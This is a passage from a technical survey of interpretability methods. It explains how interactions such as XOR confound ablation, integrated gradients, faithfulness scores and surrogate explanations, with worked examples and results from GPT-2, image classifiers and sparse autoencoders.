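Their alternative measures how much the model's error falls when it receives a concept's true value, with background data filling in the values still missing. They repeat this for every set of other concepts the model might already have, and summarise the results as three numbers for unique, redundant and synergistic contributions. Each concept in the three-way parity rule gets 0, 0 and 1/2. Each concept in an ordinary two-concept XOR gets the same numbers, so these profiles show that a concept works jointly with others, but not which ones or how many.

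To identify interacting pairs, Aghilar and colleagues apply the four-run difference to the model's errors and keep the largest positive and negative values over all sets. This prevents positive and negative values from cancelling in majority and parity. However, the largest of many noisy estimates tends to be too large, and the number of sets doubles with every added concept. They could test every set for ten attention heads of a language model, but had to sample sets when they divided an X-ray into 196 patches.

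### Splitting an output into single and joint terms

Pair scores describe how the output changes, but one may also want to know how much of a particular output comes from the combination of two concepts. MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris (2023), in *Generalized Wick Decompositions*, split the output into an average, a term for each concept alone and a joint term for each combination. For two independent concepts with values a and b, the terms are:

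- Average: the mean output over the data
- Single term for A: the mean output with A fixed at a and B resampled, minus the average
- Single term for B: the mean output with B fixed at b and A resampled, minus the average
- Joint term: the actual output minus the other three terms

For a balanced XOR of A and B, the label averages 1/2. The average is still 1/2 if we fix either concept and resample the other, so both single terms are zero. The joint term therefore accounts for the label's entire deviation from the average, which is +1/2 when the label is true and −1/2 when it is false.

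| Both concepts present, balanced data | XOR | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 1/2 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| Single term for A | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Single term for B | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Joint term | −1/2 | 1/4 | −1/4 |
| Output | 0 | 1 | 1 |

For the majority rule with all three concepts present, the average is 1/2, each single term is 1/4, each pair term is zero and the three-way term is −1/4. A practitioner who calculates terms beyond pairs therefore finds the same three-way interaction with the decomposition as with the eight-run test.

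Unlike the four-run score, the joint term depends on how common the concepts are. For independent concepts with frequencies p and q, it equals I × (a − p)(b − q). If each XOR concept appears in 10 per cent of examples, an example with both has a joint term of −2 × 0.9 × 0.9 = −1.62. The linear regression on a rare XOR leaves this term out, so its output for that example is the sum of the average and the single terms, +1.62, when the correct label is 0.

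Joint terms always average to zero over the data, so a score for the whole data set must use their absolute or squared values. MacLeod and colleagues also define an average measure, the mean output on real examples minus the mean output after resampling each concept independently. This measure reflects correlation between the concepts as well as interaction in the model. If the concepts are independent, it is zero for any rule, including a balanced XOR, so a zero is not evidence that the model treats the concepts separately.

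In a less technical post, MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris point out that leaving interactions unmeasured amounts to assuming that they are zero.

### Second-order integrated gradients

Integrated gradients (IG) can also assign part of an output to a pair of concepts. A's attribution is itself a function of the input, so applying IG to it again divides it into a part for A and a part for B. Butler and colleagues develop this idea for any number of repetitions. The second-order version is the same as Integrated Hessians, which Janizek and colleagues had introduced for pairs.

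For XOR, written as A + B − 2AB, applying integrated gradients (IG) from an all-zero baseline gives A an attribution of A − AB, which is 0 when both concepts are present. Applying IG again, to A − AB, gives A − AB/2 for A and −AB/2 for B. When both concepts are present, these are +1/2 and −1/2, so the 0 from ordinary IG is the sum of two contributions that cancel.

| Both present, all-zero baseline | XOR | AND | OR | A/2 + B/2 |
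|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary IG for A | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Part that stays with A | 1/2 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Part that goes to B | −1/2 | 1/4 | −1/4 | 0 |

Ordinary IG gives the same scores for AND, OR and the linear model A/2 + B/2 on this input, but their second-order parts differ. The part that stays with A can include some of its interaction with B. Under AND it is 1/4, although A has no effect without B. For these formulas, half of each interaction goes to the mixed parts (A's share for B and B's share for A), and the other half stays with the individual concepts.

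Second-order scores can also understate a three-way interaction. For majority with all three concepts present, each mixed part is only 1/36, because the positive contributions of the pairwise products nearly cancel the negative contribution of ABC. Applying IG a third time gives −2/27 for each of the six orders of A, B and C, or about −0.44 in total.

Butler and colleagues tested the method on 500 samples from a known function of eight inputs, which combined separate terms with products of two and three inputs. They fitted a smooth regression model, and the second- and third-order attributions recovered the products. They also examined a model of house prices in Taipei and found joint contributions from distance to the metro, number of nearby shops and latitude. The housing data have no known interactions to check these against. Some of the apparent interaction may also come from the output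 scale, because the model passes its sum through a logistic curve.

### Components that take over when others are removed

Researchers often test interactions in a trained network to find backups, which are components that do little until another component fails. A backup behaves like a concept in a two-concept OR rule, where each concept becomes necessary once the other is absent.

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, studied such interactions in GPT-2 small, on sentences where the model must choose the correct one of two names. They applied the four-run test to one attention head and the rest of the model, replacing activations with those from a prompt that gives no clue to the answer. One head they tested is a "name mover", which copies the correct name. Inserting its original output when everything else came from the uninformative prompt raised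 the model's preference for the correct name by 2.575. Removing the same head from the normal run lowered the preference by only 0.294. The interaction score is therefore −2.281, and ranking heads by removal alone puts this one twelfth instead of first.

This is still one score per head, so it doesn't show which components the head interacts with. Four known backup heads that behave like name movers also have negative interactions with the rest of the model, which suggests that they substitute for the name movers. But for three of the four, removing the name movers changed the head's effect by at most 0.02. The effects of other backup heads changed more, including one that grew from 0.05 to 0.31. Vaidyanathan and colleagues could distinguish these cases only by testing specific heads and groups together.

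Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, propose a cheaper search for backups when some important components are already known. The method, CoAx, measures the effect of ablating each candidate in the intact model and again after removing the known set. A candidate's score is the growth in the size of its effect:

score = size of effect with the known set removed − size of effect in the intact model.

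The size is a weighted sum of squared changes in the scores of all possible next words. Words with higher probability under the intact model get more weight, and a shift common to all the scores doesn't affect the size.

For GPT-2 small, the known set was three name mover heads, and the researchers looked for eight documented backups among the other 141 heads. Removing the name movers reduced the model's preference for the correct name only from 2.57 to 2.29. The researchers evaluated the rankings by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen head that is not a backup, so a random ranking would average 0.5.

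| Ranking of candidate heads | Extra model runs | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Effect in the intact model | 141 | 0.603 |
| Effect after removing the name movers | 142 | 0.758 |
| Growth, from pairwise interactions only | 567 | 0.927 |
| Growth, with all name movers removed together (CoAx) | 283 | 0.941 |

Most of the improvement comes from comparing the two states. Removing the whole set at once also includes interactions among three or more heads, without a separate run for each combination. As a control, Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and chose the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth and in the damage caused by removing them. With those sets, the average AUC fell to 0.40, so the ranking depends on which heads are removed.

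The ranking had an AUC of 0.941, but only four of its top eight heads were documented backups. The other four may also compensate for the name movers. When the researchers removed the name movers and held all eight heads at their original outputs, so that these heads couldn't respond, the preference for the correct name fell by a further 0.90. The drop was 0.57 for the documented backups and 0.27 for random heads. But holding heads chosen because they are active at the same time as the name movers gave a drop of 1.97, so a large drop alone doesn't show that heads are backups.

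The evidence beyond this one task is weaker. The scores correlated positively with independently measured compensation in 11 of 12 further tests, but the average correlation was only about 0.12. On eight other language models, the selected heads did better than random ones at completing a partial account of how the model repeats earlier text. They beat the next-best heads of the relevant type, a stronger comparison, on five of the eight.

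CoAx would also miss a perfect XOR partner. Adding B has an effect of −1 when A is present and +1 once A is removed. These effects are the same size, so B's score is zero. This is consistent with CoAx's purpose, since it is meant to find components that become more important, but someone looking for interactions in general should compare the signed effects rather than their sizes.

### Searching through many pairs

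The number of runs needed to test every pair grows quickly with the number of concepts. A set of 1,000 concepts has 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples. On an example that contains all the concepts, the removal version of the pair test takes one intact run, 1,000 single removals and 499,500 double removals. Even if no concepts interacted, a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm on each pair would produce about 25,000 false alarms.

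Selecting concepts with large linear weights before testing pairs discards both concepts in a balanced XOR. Selecting by the absolute effect of single ablations is safer, because XOR concepts score highly on it. Keeping 100 of the 1,000 concepts this way reduces the search to 4,950 pairs, but it can miss redundant concepts, such as the three in a majority rule when they always occur together.

Removing concepts in groups can reveal that redundancy. MacLeod and colleagues suggest ablating a set of components together and comparing the result with the sum of the single effects. If the two differ, some of the components interact, and splitting the group can show which ones. If the two are equal, that is weaker evidence that none interact, because interactions can cancel. For example, if a model outputs (A AND B) + (C OR D) and all four concepts are present, the single effects are 1, 1, 0 and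 0, which sum to 2. Removing all four concepts also changes the output by 2, even though both pairs interact.

Finding which concepts interact with one known concept takes only two runs per candidate, as in CoAx, or about 2,000 runs for 1,000 concepts. *How does this interaction affect me?* (2020) finds larger combinations by detecting interacting pairs and merging them into sets. This avoids testing every triple, but it can only merge pairs it has already detected, so it would fail on the majority rule if pair scores were averaged over the third concept.

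Other methods search for a small number of important combinations without testing every possible one. *SPEX* (2025) uses a sparse Fourier transform, which, for binary inputs, looks for the few large coefficients in the product expansion. *ProxySPEX* (2025) describes SPEX as the first robust method of this kind to reach about 1,000 features, compared with about 20 for an earlier framework. Such a search suits a balanced XOR because the XOR consists of a single product. Shortcuts that look for a combination only where its members also have individual effects work poorly on a balanced XOR.

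The four-run test on new examples is a useful final check, whichever method is used to shorten the list of pairs. The search selects the pairs that look strongest on the original examples, so their scores on those examples are probably too high.

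## Scoring whether an importance ranking is faithful

After ranking concepts by weight, ablation effect or attribution, a practitioner still has to check the ranking. A trained network has no known correct ranking to compare against, so researchers use faithfulness scores, which measure how well an explanation matches what the model does. They compute most of these scores by removing concepts and comparing the change in the output with what the ranking implies. These scores therefore share the difficulties of ablation, and a correct ranking can score badly when concepts interact.

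### Computing the main scores

A deletion curve tests the order of the concepts. The practitioner removes them one by one, most important first, without restoring any, and records the output after each removal. For a single example, the output is usually the model's score for the class it originally predicted. For a whole data set, it can be the accuracy. A good ranking should make the output fall early, so a smaller area under the curve is better. An insertion curve starts with every concept removed and restores the most important ones first, so a larger area is better.

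A correlation score also tests the sizes of the attributions. For each of many sets S of concepts, the practitioner calculates two numbers:

- Predicted change: the sum of the attributions of the concepts in S
- Observed change: f(x) − f(x with every concept in S removed)

The score is the correlation between the predicted and observed changes over all the sets. It is 1 if the observed change rises in a straight line with the predicted one.

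The surrogate approach compares the model with a surrogate, which is a simple formula built from the explanation, such as a sum of concept values weighted by their importances. The practitioner measures how far the surrogate's output is from the model's on each example, without removing any concepts.

### A planted example with ten concepts

These scores are easiest to understand if we choose the labelling rule ourselves and then score rankings of the concepts. Suppose a data set has ten independent, balanced concepts, and the label is the XOR of two of them, A and B. A non-linear model has learned the rule exactly and ignores the other eight concepts.

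The true linear weight of every concept is zero. With 1,000 examples, each estimated weight is typically about 0.03 from zero, so ranking the concepts by the size of their weights only ranks sampling noise. More data make the estimated weights smaller but don't improve the order. All 45 possible pairs of concepts are equally likely to take the top two places. Of these, 28 contain neither A nor B, 16 contain one of them, and one contains both.

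Setting the linear ranking's top two concepts to zero in every example leaves the model's accuracy at 100 per cent in the 28 cases where that ranking missed both A and B. A ranking by average absolute ablation effect puts A and B first, and setting them to zero reduces the accuracy to 50 per cent, which is chance. Average absolute attributions from integrated gradients (IG) with an all-zero baseline give the same top two.

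This result is less decisive than it looks, because accuracy also falls to 50 per cent when only one of the top two concepts is relevant. A linear ranking therefore passes the test by luck for 17 of the 45 possible top pairs. Repeating the procedure on fresh samples would show when a pass was luck, since the linear ranking would change each time.

The full curves give more information than a single removal. The next table gives the average accuracy over the eleven points of each curve, from no concepts removed or restored to all ten.

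| Order of the ten concepts | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| A and B first | 54.5% | 90.9% |
| A first, B last | 54.5% | 54.5% |
| A and B last | 90.9% | 54.5% |
| Average over all orders | 66.7% | 66.7% |

Removing A is enough to ruin the predictions, so the deletion score is as good for the ranking that puts B last as for the correct one. The insertion score distinguishes the two rankings, because the model needs both concepts to get the labels right. When either concept can replace the other, the deletion score is more useful. If both concepts of an OR label are present, removing one changes nothing, so only the deletion curve can show whether the ranking also puts the other near the top. Reporting both curves covers both cases, and the average over random orders gives a reference level for each curve.

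### What the scores get wrong

Rankings are harder to score on single examples than on averages. When both XOR concepts are present, the output is 0. Removing A raises it to 1, and then removing B returns it to 0, so the deletion curve is 0, 1, 0. If we instead plot the model's support for its original prediction, "false", the curve is 1, 0, 1, which has the same area. Both curves end at the value where they started, even though both concepts have been removed.

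| Every concept present | XOR | AND | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output during deletion | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 |
| Output during insertion | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 |

The concepts within each rule are interchangeable, so every order gives the same curve. The differences between the columns therefore come from the rules, not from the quality of the rankings. Areas can be used to compare two rankings of the same example, but a smaller area for one example doesn't mean that it has a better explanation than another example.

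Accuracy over the whole data set hides this reversal. In the planted example, accuracy is 50 per cent after removing A and does not change after removing B too, but the model is right on different examples. With only A removed, it is right wherever A was absent. With both removed, it always outputs "false", so it is right wherever A and B agreed.

The correlation score does worse because it assumes that effects add. In the XOR example with both concepts present, the correct single-ablation effects are −1 for A and −1 for B. With these as the attributions, the predicted and observed changes are both −1 when either concept is removed alone. When both are removed, the predicted change is −2 but the observed change is 0. Across these three removals, the more negative prediction goes with the less negative observation, so the correlation is exactly −1, the worst possible score, even though each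 ablation effect is correct.

The correlation also depends on which sets the practitioner includes. Adding the empty set, for which the predicted and observed changes are both zero, changes the correlation for XOR from −1 to 0. The table gives the results for all three rules when every concept is present. A dash means the correlation is undefined because all the predicted changes or all the observed changes are equal.

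| Attributions and sets | XOR | AND | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation, without the empty set | −1 | – | – |
| Ablation, with the empty set | 0 | 0.82 | – |
| IG from zero, without the empty set | – | – | 0.88 |
| IG from zero, with the empty set | – | 0.82 | 0.87 |

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, describe a version of the correlation score that compares only sets of one fixed size. With two concepts, this version gives no score for the XOR example, because both single removals produce the same pair of numbers. With the eight irrelevant concepts from the planted example added, the correlation over the 45 sets of two concepts is 0.84. Only one of these sets contains both A and B, so the failure of their effects to add hardly changes the result. The same ablation effects for the same rule can therefore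 score −1 or 0.84, depending on how the practitioner forms the sets and how many irrelevant concepts are present.

### Judging ablation by an ablation score

The first step of a deletion curve is a single ablation. If a practitioner ranks an example's concepts by how much removing each one lowers the output, and then scores the ranking by deletion, no other ranking can do better at that step. The step repeats the calculation that produced the ranking, so a good score there is not further evidence that the ranking is faithful.

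Explanation infidelity, a score that averages the squared difference between predicted and observed changes in the output, is completely circular if the test removes one concept at a time. The observed changes are then the single-ablation effects themselves, so using those effects as attributions gives zero infidelity for any model. Shanklin and colleagues use this fact in an example where removing four features one at a time lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Attributions of 12, 3, 2 and 1 are therefore the only ones with zero infidelity.

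The advantage disappears when the test also removes pairs. In the XOR example with both concepts present, infidelity is the squared error averaged over removing A, removing B and removing both. The ablation effects have an infidelity of 4/3, all of it from the joint removal. IG from an all-zero baseline scores better, with an infidelity of 2/3, even though it gives both concepts zero importance. Neither method is at fault, because no two scores can match both individual changes and also add up to the joint change.

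Using the same replacement value for the explanation and the test can also confirm an error. The model B + 4A(1 − A) outputs B on every real input, but mean ablation gives A an effect of −1. If the deletion test also replaces A with its mean of 0.5, the output rises to B + 1, and the model appears to classify every example as true. Accuracy falls from 100 to 50 per cent, which seems to show that A was important. If the test instead replaces A with its value from another example, the output doesn't change. Using a different replacement for the test than for the ranking is an easy way to guard against this error, although it doesn't help if both replacements create unrealistic inputs.

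Retraining a network on the altered data is another way to avoid unfamiliar inputs, but the alterations can leak the label. Suppose an explanation of an XOR model masks A whenever the label is false and masks nothing when the label is true. A network trained on the masked data can read the label from the mask, without using the values of A or B. It would reach full accuracy, and a practitioner might conclude that the explanation had kept the right information.

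### Why the last layer looks best

These conflicts disappear when concepts contribute separately. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) adapts the deletion, insertion and correlation scores to concepts that an algorithm extracts from an image network's activations. The algorithm approximates each activation vector as a weighted sum of concept directions, with one coefficient per concept. To remove a concept, they set its coefficient to zero, rebuild the activations and run the rest of the network.

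They prove that IG, occlusion (ablation to a fixed value), gradient times input, and RISE, which estimates importance from many random removals, are optimal for all three scores if the concepts come from the penultimate layer. The proof requires a class's score to be a linear function of the activations. Each concept then contributes a fixed amount to the score, equal to its coefficient times a weight. Removing several concepts lowers the score by the sum of their contributions, so for any number of removals, removing the concepts with the largest contributions lowers it most. IG with a zero baseline, ablation to zero and gradient times input all return exactly these contributions.

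The argument fails when concepts interact. For example, a model might output 3 if A and B agree and 0 if they differ, plus 1 if a third concept C is present. With all three present, the output is 4. Removing A or B alone lowers it by 3, and removing C alone lowers it by 1. IG from an all-zero baseline gives 0 to A, 0 to B and 1 to C.

| Order of removal | Output, from no removals to three | Average after removals |
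|---|---|---|
| A, B, C (by ablation effect) | 4, 1, 4, 3 | 2.67 |
| C, A, B (by IG) | 4, 3, 0, 3 | 2.00 |
| A, C, B (best possible) | 4, 1, 0, 3 | 1.33 |

A lower average is better, so the ranking by ablation effect scores worst, although it correctly puts the two concepts with the largest individual effects first. IG gives those two concepts zero attribution but scores better. The best order separates A from B, because removing the second undoes the effect of removing the first. Choosing the ranking with the best deletion score would therefore put B below C, even though the output depends on B exactly as it does on A.

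Fel and colleagues also computed the three scores at several depths of a ResNet50 image classifier, averaging over ten classes. Importance estimates generally became more faithful towards the end of the network, so they recommend extracting concepts from the penultimate layer. This is good advice for getting an explanation that practitioners can check with these scores, but it leads them away from the earlier layers where an XOR would be computed. Importance scores in the penultimate layer won't show which concepts went into the XOR.

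### Replacing deletion with a linear surrogate

Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, reject deletion scores altogether for two reasons that also apply to ablation. A replacement value may not remove the concept cleanly, and the altered activations may be unlike any the model has processed. Kumar and Ahuja cite work in which researchers changed a model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs so that explanations would hide its dependence on undesirable features.

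These objections are serious for deletion in a network's activations or in pixels, but weaker for the worked examples, where each concept is a separate input and all combinations of 0 and 1 are valid. The 0, 1, 0 curve for XOR is a different problem, because it arises even when deletion is perfect and the inputs are realistic.

Their alternative, Surrogate Faithfulness (SURF), predicts each class score by a weighted sum:

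predicted score for class c = Σₖ (importance of concept k for c) × (strength of concept k in the example).

One version of the error is the mean absolute difference between the predicted and actual class scores. The other converts both sets of scores to probabilities and takes half the sum of the absolute differences, giving a number from 0 to 1. Kumar and Ahuja want the surrogate to be as simple as possible because it stands for the calculation a reader must do to get from the explanation to the prediction. They also require the surrogate to use the importances and the error to cover every class.

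Two older surrogates lack these properties. Both try to rebuild the network's activations from the concepts and then run the original last layer, without using the importances. To compare the three surrogates, Kumar and Ahuja wrote out an image classifier's last layer as a perfect explanation. They randomised the importances, then the concept directions as well. The table gives the probability error.

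| Explanation | SURF | Rebuilding with the explanation's own formula | Rebuilding with a trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.865 |
| Random importances | 0.862 | 0.000 | 0.865 |
| Random importances and concepts | 0.883 | 0.882 | 0.125 |

Only SURF's error rises at both steps. The surrogate with its own trained network gives its best score to random concepts, so a flexible surrogate can make a meaningless explanation look faithful. The test somewhat favours SURF because the perfect explanation has the same form as SURF's formula, but it is still a useful check for other scores and is easy to repeat.

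The random importances also show that accuracy, measured as agreement with the model's chosen class, can make an explanation look nearly complete when its probability error is large. With them, SURF's surrogate chose the same class as the model for 97.5 per cent of images, despite a probability error of 0.862. In a separate comparison of seven methods for finding concepts, ICE matched the model's class for 98.9 per cent of images but had a probability error of 0.628.

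SURF can also change which method looks better. The paper introducing HU-MCD, which extracts concepts from parts of images, reported that the method was more faithful than its predecessor, MCD, according to a deletion score. Using SURF, Kumar and Ahuja found this only when both methods used few concepts. With more concepts, MCD had the smaller error.

A linear surrogate can capture very little of an XOR. Suppose the explanation consists of the right two concepts, A and B, and the output is the 0/1 label. In a balanced XOR, any weighted sum of A and B has a mean absolute error of at least 1/2, with or without a constant. Without a constant, every pair of weights between 0 and 1 gives exactly 1/2. For example, weights of 1 are right on three rows and off by 2 on the fourth, while weights of 0 are off by 1 on two rows. The score is therefore the same whether an explanation calls both concepts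 important or neither.

Mean absolute error discriminates poorly on such small tables. Under AND too, weights of zero tie for the lowest error, which is 1/4. Squared error does distinguish the rules, because the best linear surrogate is then the linear regression, which fits AND and majority much better than XOR. For XOR, however, that regression gives both concepts zero weight, so the explanation with the lowest squared error misses the label's dependence on both.

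A linear surrogate can represent XOR perfectly if "exactly one of A and B" is one of the concepts. This condition holds in the last layer of a network that gets the XOR right, which is where Kumar and Ahuja apply SURF. They say that SURF does not cover earlier layers, where the relation between concepts and output is non-linear, and leave that extension to future work.

For a short ranking of binary concepts, a lookup table is a better surrogate. It stores the average model output for each combination of the top-ranked concepts. In the planted example, a table for A and B reproduces every output, while a table for any other pair does no better than chance. The table needs no unrealistic inputs and can represent any interaction among the chosen concepts. It doesn't assign each concept a single number, so it tests which concepts the ranking selected but not how the ranking weighted them. The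 number of entries doubles with each added concept, which soon makes the table hard to read and to fill with data.

### Tests on AND, OR and XOR data

Planted rules also let researchers directly test importance rankings on trained networks. Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025), in *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, used artificial data sets called ANDOR, which combine AND, OR and XOR gates. Most also include inputs that don't affect the label. An importance method should rank the inputs needed for a classification above these irrelevant ones, so the researchers can count its mistakes without deleting any inputs.

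One study trained small convolutional networks and transformers on 21 data sets, each containing every combination of inputs, and compared 14 importance methods. The main results come from networks that classified every example correctly. One error rate is the share of examples in which at least one needed input scored below the highest-scored irrelevant input. It averaged 26 per cent for integrated gradients, the lowest of the 14, and 53 per cent for the worst method. No method was consistently right for any type of gate.

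The next table shows this error rate over all the data sets, with both classes weighted equally. It also shows the average rank of six methods on data with a single type of gate, where 1 is best and 14 is worst.

| Method | AND, rank | OR, rank | XOR, rank | Error rate, all data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 4.50 | 5.06 | 4.75 | 26% |
| Feature permutation | 7.81 | 8.94 | 3.50 | 35% |
| DeepLift | 5.88 | 7.75 | 5.38 | 32% |
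| LRP-Rollout | 6.06 | 3.75 | 8.56 | 35% |
| KernelSHAP | 7.69 | 9.31 | 8.75 | 45% |
| GradCAM++ | 8.88 | 9.88 | 10.13 | 50% |

Feature permutation, a relative of ablation, ranked best of the 14 methods on XOR but did poorly on OR. This fits the worked examples, in which ablating one input detects an XOR but misses an OR when both inputs are present. KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values, ranked low on both XOR and OR. Integrated gradients ranked near the top for all three gates.

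The ranks are only suggestive evidence for these explanations. They combine several measures, and IG did badly on one of them, how well scores can be compared between examples. They also compare methods within one type of gate, so IG's similar ranks on XOR and AND don't mean that it performed equally well on both. Schwenke and Atzmueller report that all the methods generally performed poorly on data sets containing XOR gates.

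For each method, they tried keeping negative scores, setting them to zero and taking absolute values, and used whichever gave the fewest mistakes on needed inputs. IG did best with absolute values, which is consistent with the concern that an input with a negative attribution can still be important. Because they chose the treatment using the same measure they report in the results, every method probably looks slightly better than it would on new data.

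The study also shows how much information can leak when a network is retrained after masking. Schwenke and Atzmueller masked every input that scored no higher than the highest-scored irrelevant one, then retrained the networks. Accuracy exceeded what the remaining values logically allow by an average of 22 percentage points for IG and 54 for GradCAM++. Allowing for informed guesses about the masked values reduced these gaps to 14 and 20 points. The remaining gaps probably came from information in the pattern of the masks, so high accuracy after retraining is weak evidence that an explanation kept the right inputs.

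ANDOR covers IG and a relative of ablation, but has no linear score for the whole data set and no majority rule. Schwenke and Atzmueller suggest that XOR may be the exception in practice, because one object in an image rarely rules out another. They argue from examples and did not measure how often real tasks contain XOR rules.

### An XOR in images

*XAI-TRIS* (2023) provides a similar test for images. Each image combines a known pattern with a noisy background, and the test includes problems that a linear model can't solve. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) describes a version with 40,000 images of 64 by 64 pixels. The patterns are tetrominoes, shapes made of four squares. In the XOR condition, every image contains two different tetrominoes, and the class determines whether each one is added to the background or subtracted from it.

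If the class depends only on whether the signs of the two shapes agree, and all four sign combinations are equally common, averaging the images in each class cancels out both shapes. An explanation of a network that has learned this rule should still highlight both shapes, and the researchers can compare its heatmap with the shapes' known positions.

This comparison measures something slightly different from a faithfulness score. When the background noise is smoothed, neighbouring pixels share some of it, so the network can use a pixel outside a shape, called a suppressor, to help remove noise from a pixel inside. For example, if x₁ = signal + noise and x₂ = noise, the model x₁ − x₂ recovers the signal. The second input has no association with the signal, but the model depends on it, so ablating it changes the output.

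The benchmark counts importance outside the shapes as a false positive. *EXACT* (2024), a platform for testing explanation methods, reports that many methods highlight suppressors and perform worse as a result. That is a fair criticism if the aim is to find the pixels that carry information about the class. But some of these "false positives" may be correct if the aim is to find the pixels the network uses, because the known positions of the shapes come from the data and don't show what a particular network does with the background.

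### Why the criteria disagree

Faithfulness scores can disagree even when each is measured correctly. Shanklin and colleagues examined eight and found that they differ in which altered inputs they use, what response they count in the explanation's favour, and how they combine the results. Some test whether attributions predict changes in the output. Others test whether the output depends on the selected features, or whether those features are enough to preserve it.

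Comprehensiveness and sufficiency show the conflict in its simplest form. Both score a selected set of concepts by the model's support for its original prediction:

- Comprehensiveness: the drop in support after removing the set, where higher is better
- Sufficiency: the drop in support after removing everything except the set, where lower is better

For the XOR example with both concepts present, the original prediction is "false", with a support of 1.

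| Selected concepts | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| A only | 1 (best) | 1 (worst) |
| A and B | 0 (worst) | 0 (best) |

Removing A changes the prediction, but removing both concepts restores it, so comprehensiveness is higher when only A is selected than when both are. Sufficiency is higher when both are selected, because keeping both preserves the prediction and keeping only A changes it. An empty selection also gets a perfect sufficiency score here, because an input with no concepts has the same label. A high sufficiency score alone is therefore not evidence that the selected concepts matter.

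Such reversals don't require an XOR. In the four-feature example, Shanklin and colleagues use a model whose output never falls when a feature is added. The original output is 20. They compare three sets of attributions, judging the two highest-ranked features of each by comprehensiveness and sufficiency.

| Attributions | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
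|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

A different set of attributions does best on each score. The attributions that exactly match the effect of removing each feature on its own are the worst of the three on the other two scores, because the effect of removing or keeping two features together is not the sum of their individual effects.

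Shanklin and colleagues argue that "faithful" is an incomplete requirement until someone states what the explanation is meant to show. A list of concepts may mean that the prediction depends on them or that they are enough to produce it. A list of attributions may be meant to predict the effect of each single change, to divide the output among the concepts, or only to rank them. On this view, a practitioner has to settle a disagreement by deciding what the explanation is meant to show, not by finding the most accurate score.

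US lenders must send rejected applicants a notice giving the principal reasons for the decision. Suppose a short credit history and high use of available credit together raise a model's risk score by 4, but neither raises it alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. The first two factors follow an AND rule, so each gets a Shapley value of 2. A notice listing the two factors with the highest Shapley values would name late payments and enquiries, although correcting either of the interacting factors would lower the score by 4.

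Ranking by single ablation would instead put credit history and credit use at the top. That would help an applicant whose credit use had been recorded wrongly, but correcting both factors lowers the risk no more than correcting one. Correcting late payments and one of the interacting factors lowers it by 7, the most that any two corrections can achieve, so this pair would score highest on comprehensiveness. With an OR rule, where either factor is enough for the whole penalty, single ablation would give both factors a score of zero.

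Shanklin and colleagues point out that the regulations require the reasons in a notice to be accurate but don't specify how to divide a joint effect. They don't propose one rule for all notices. There is a case for naming both interacting factors if the notice is meant to help applicants find errors, but naming both wastes one of the notice's two places if it is meant to tell applicants which two improvements would help most.

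## Applying the measures to the internal features of language models

A language model's activations do not come already divided into concepts. To score importance inside such a model, a practitioner first needs a list of candidate concepts and a number for how strongly each one is present in a given text. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) supplies both. It is a small network that researchers train on the activations of one layer. Its encoder converts an activation vector h into a long list of feature values z₁, z₂ and so on, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds the vector from them:

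h ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

Each feature has a fixed direction d, and b is a constant vector. A typical SAE has tens of thousands of features. Researchers usually label a feature by reading the texts where its value is highest, so the label describes when the feature is active rather than how it affects the output.

Ablating a feature means setting its value to zero, rebuilding the vector and running the remaining layers on it. The rebuilt vector only approximates h, so comparing this run with the original would mix the feature's effect with the SAE's errors. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by running the model on two rebuilt vectors, one with the feature and one without it. Subtracting the feature's contribution, zd, from the original activations also avoids the problem, because the SAE's error is then the same in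 both runs. Researchers can also steer the model by adding a multiple of d.

An SAE can change which importance scores are zero. Its encoder typically computes each feature by taking a weighted sum of the activations and setting the result to zero if it is too small. Suppose a layer has one direction for A and another for B. One feature could then compute A − B and another B − A, each with negative values set to zero. The first is active only for A without B, and the second only for B without A. As in the toy task with the square and the circle, a linear model can predict the XOR label from these two features. Whether training produces such features depends on the data and the SAE. Finding them doesn't show that the model had combined A and B, because the encoder may have done so.

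### Can a probe find the combination?

A practitioner can check directly whether a layer contains the combination by training a linear probe to predict the XOR of two concepts from the activations. In *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*, Marks (2024) did this to try to refute a suggestion by Rohin Shah, which Marks thought implausible. Shah had proposed that when a linear probe can find two concepts in a language model, a linear probe can also find their XOR, even if the model has no obvious use for it. He made the claim only for the case under discussion, though he guessed that the pattern was common.

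The data were 1,500 statements about the locations of cities and their 1,500 negations, such as "The city of Chicago is not in Madagascar." Marks put "Alice:" in front of half the statements and their negations, and "Bob:" in front of the rest. Every text therefore had three properties: whether it began with "Alice", whether it contained "not", and whether it was true. He recorded LLaMA-2-13B's layer 14 activations at the final full stop and trained logistic regression probes on 80 per cent of the texts.

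On the remaining texts, probes had perfect or nearly perfect accuracy for every XOR that Marks tried. One of these was the XOR of "begins with Alice" and "contains not", which has no natural meaning. A linear rule on the values of the two concepts can get at most 75 per cent of a balanced XOR right.

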